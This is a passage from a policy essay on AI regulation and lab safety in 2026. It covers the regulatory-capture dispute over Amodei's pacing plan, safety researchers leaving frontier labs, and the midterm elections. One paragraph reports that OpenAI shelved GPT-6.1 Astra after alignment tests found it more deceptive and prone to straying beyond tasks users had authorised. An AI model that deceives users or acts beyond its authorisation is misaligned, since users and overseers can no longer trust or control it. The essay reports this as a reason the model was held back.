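David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies wanted rules that they could afford and start-ups could not. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. Sacks argued that a large lab with a single family of models can absorb them, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that other businesses use.

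Critics on the left were suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but didn't want the regulation to come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei gave their suspicion some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of his November essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, so investors don't seem to have expected pacing to cost them much.

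The details of the plan fit the charge of regulatory capture less well. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want one weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complied. Amodei rejected both. He wanted states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The waiting period would also apply to companies with much more capable new models, which a start-up building custom office tools does not have.

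Sacks's objection would be stronger against a law that applied the same audits to everyone. But exempting small models carries its own risk. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A company can also profit from a rule and sincerely believe in it. Whatever Amodei's motives, his plan would slow the leading labs a little, and Sacks preferred not to slow them.

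### Whether safety researchers should leave

While their chief executives were asking for limits, some safety researchers had decided they could do more good elsewhere. Coxon told Time that people stayed at Anthropic out of a kind of fatalism, accepting that the race was happening and trying to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they saw a decent chance of disaster. Two days later, Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

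David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He granted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and said he was not judging those who stayed. But he argued that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect governments to act in time either, even though the companies were asking them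 to.

Bengio offered LawZero as an alternative to working at the labs. The non-profit, which he founded in Montreal, aims to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. He was recruiting, so he had an interest in drawing researchers away from the labs, though it was probably no larger than the companies' interest in keeping them.

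In his November essay, Amodei made the fullest case for working inside an AI company. His strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is for a company to show that a responsible practice is possible and then use competition to spread it. For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the press sometimes apply the same pressure.

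This influence depends on researchers' goodwill, which the alienation argument says the safety community should protect. It works only if many talented researchers care about safety and the companies believe that they do. Mowshowitz liked the mechanism but objected that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices whether or not he cares about them, so rivals may get a false idea of what recruits want. His larger objection was that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and another towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

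A researcher who leaves a lab might still be able to see inside one, with more freedom to report what they find. Benton was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe companies' AI systems are. In September Amodei named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted to embed in every lab, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some such evaluators. But somebody inside still has to act on the findings, and evaluators can't do the company's alignment research. Bengio's appeal is stronger for people whose work mainly helps to ship the next model than for those who can hold one back.

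### What insiders have been able to change

The clearest example of a lab holding back a model is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to tasks users had authorised. Somebody had to design those tests, run them and persuade the company to accept a result that meant shelving a release, and outside campaigners could not have done any of this.

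OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. Jasper Jackson argued in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, that scrapping the model seemed to be a good decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. A company that shelves a model voluntarily can decide differently next time, perhaps when a rival is further ahead.

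VandeHei and Allen describe reporting by their colleague Madison Mills that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this reporting when he announced the delays. Anthropic's six weeks of delay fall far short of what these employees wanted, but are more than any lab gave the signatories of the 2023 letter.

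The insiders had much less success with the government. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says the September warnings ran into political intransigence in Washington. By late October, AI's leaders were becoming "a monumental political liability", according to Curi's *Washington's message to AI execs* (2026). At the start of December, VandeHei and Allen could cite no new laws or real enforcement. The White House accord did encourage outside evaluation, but the companies had volunteered for it.

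The alienation argument depends on the assumption that governments listen to AI researchers. In the autumn of 2026, the safety community had the support of people whose opposition it had once feared most. The chief executives and chief scientists of the leading labs were asking for limits, but the federal government still did not legislate.

### The November elections

Elections gave the safety community another way to gain influence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections and pro-safety groups did well. Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes strong AI legislation much more likely, according to the article.

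None of this required the goodwill of AI researchers. It is also limited evidence of the campaign groups' influence, because AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Democrats won easily, so a group that backed them would have looked effective whatever it spent its money on. The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any law it passes will probably need the signature of President Trump, whose adviser had just dismissed Amodei's plan.
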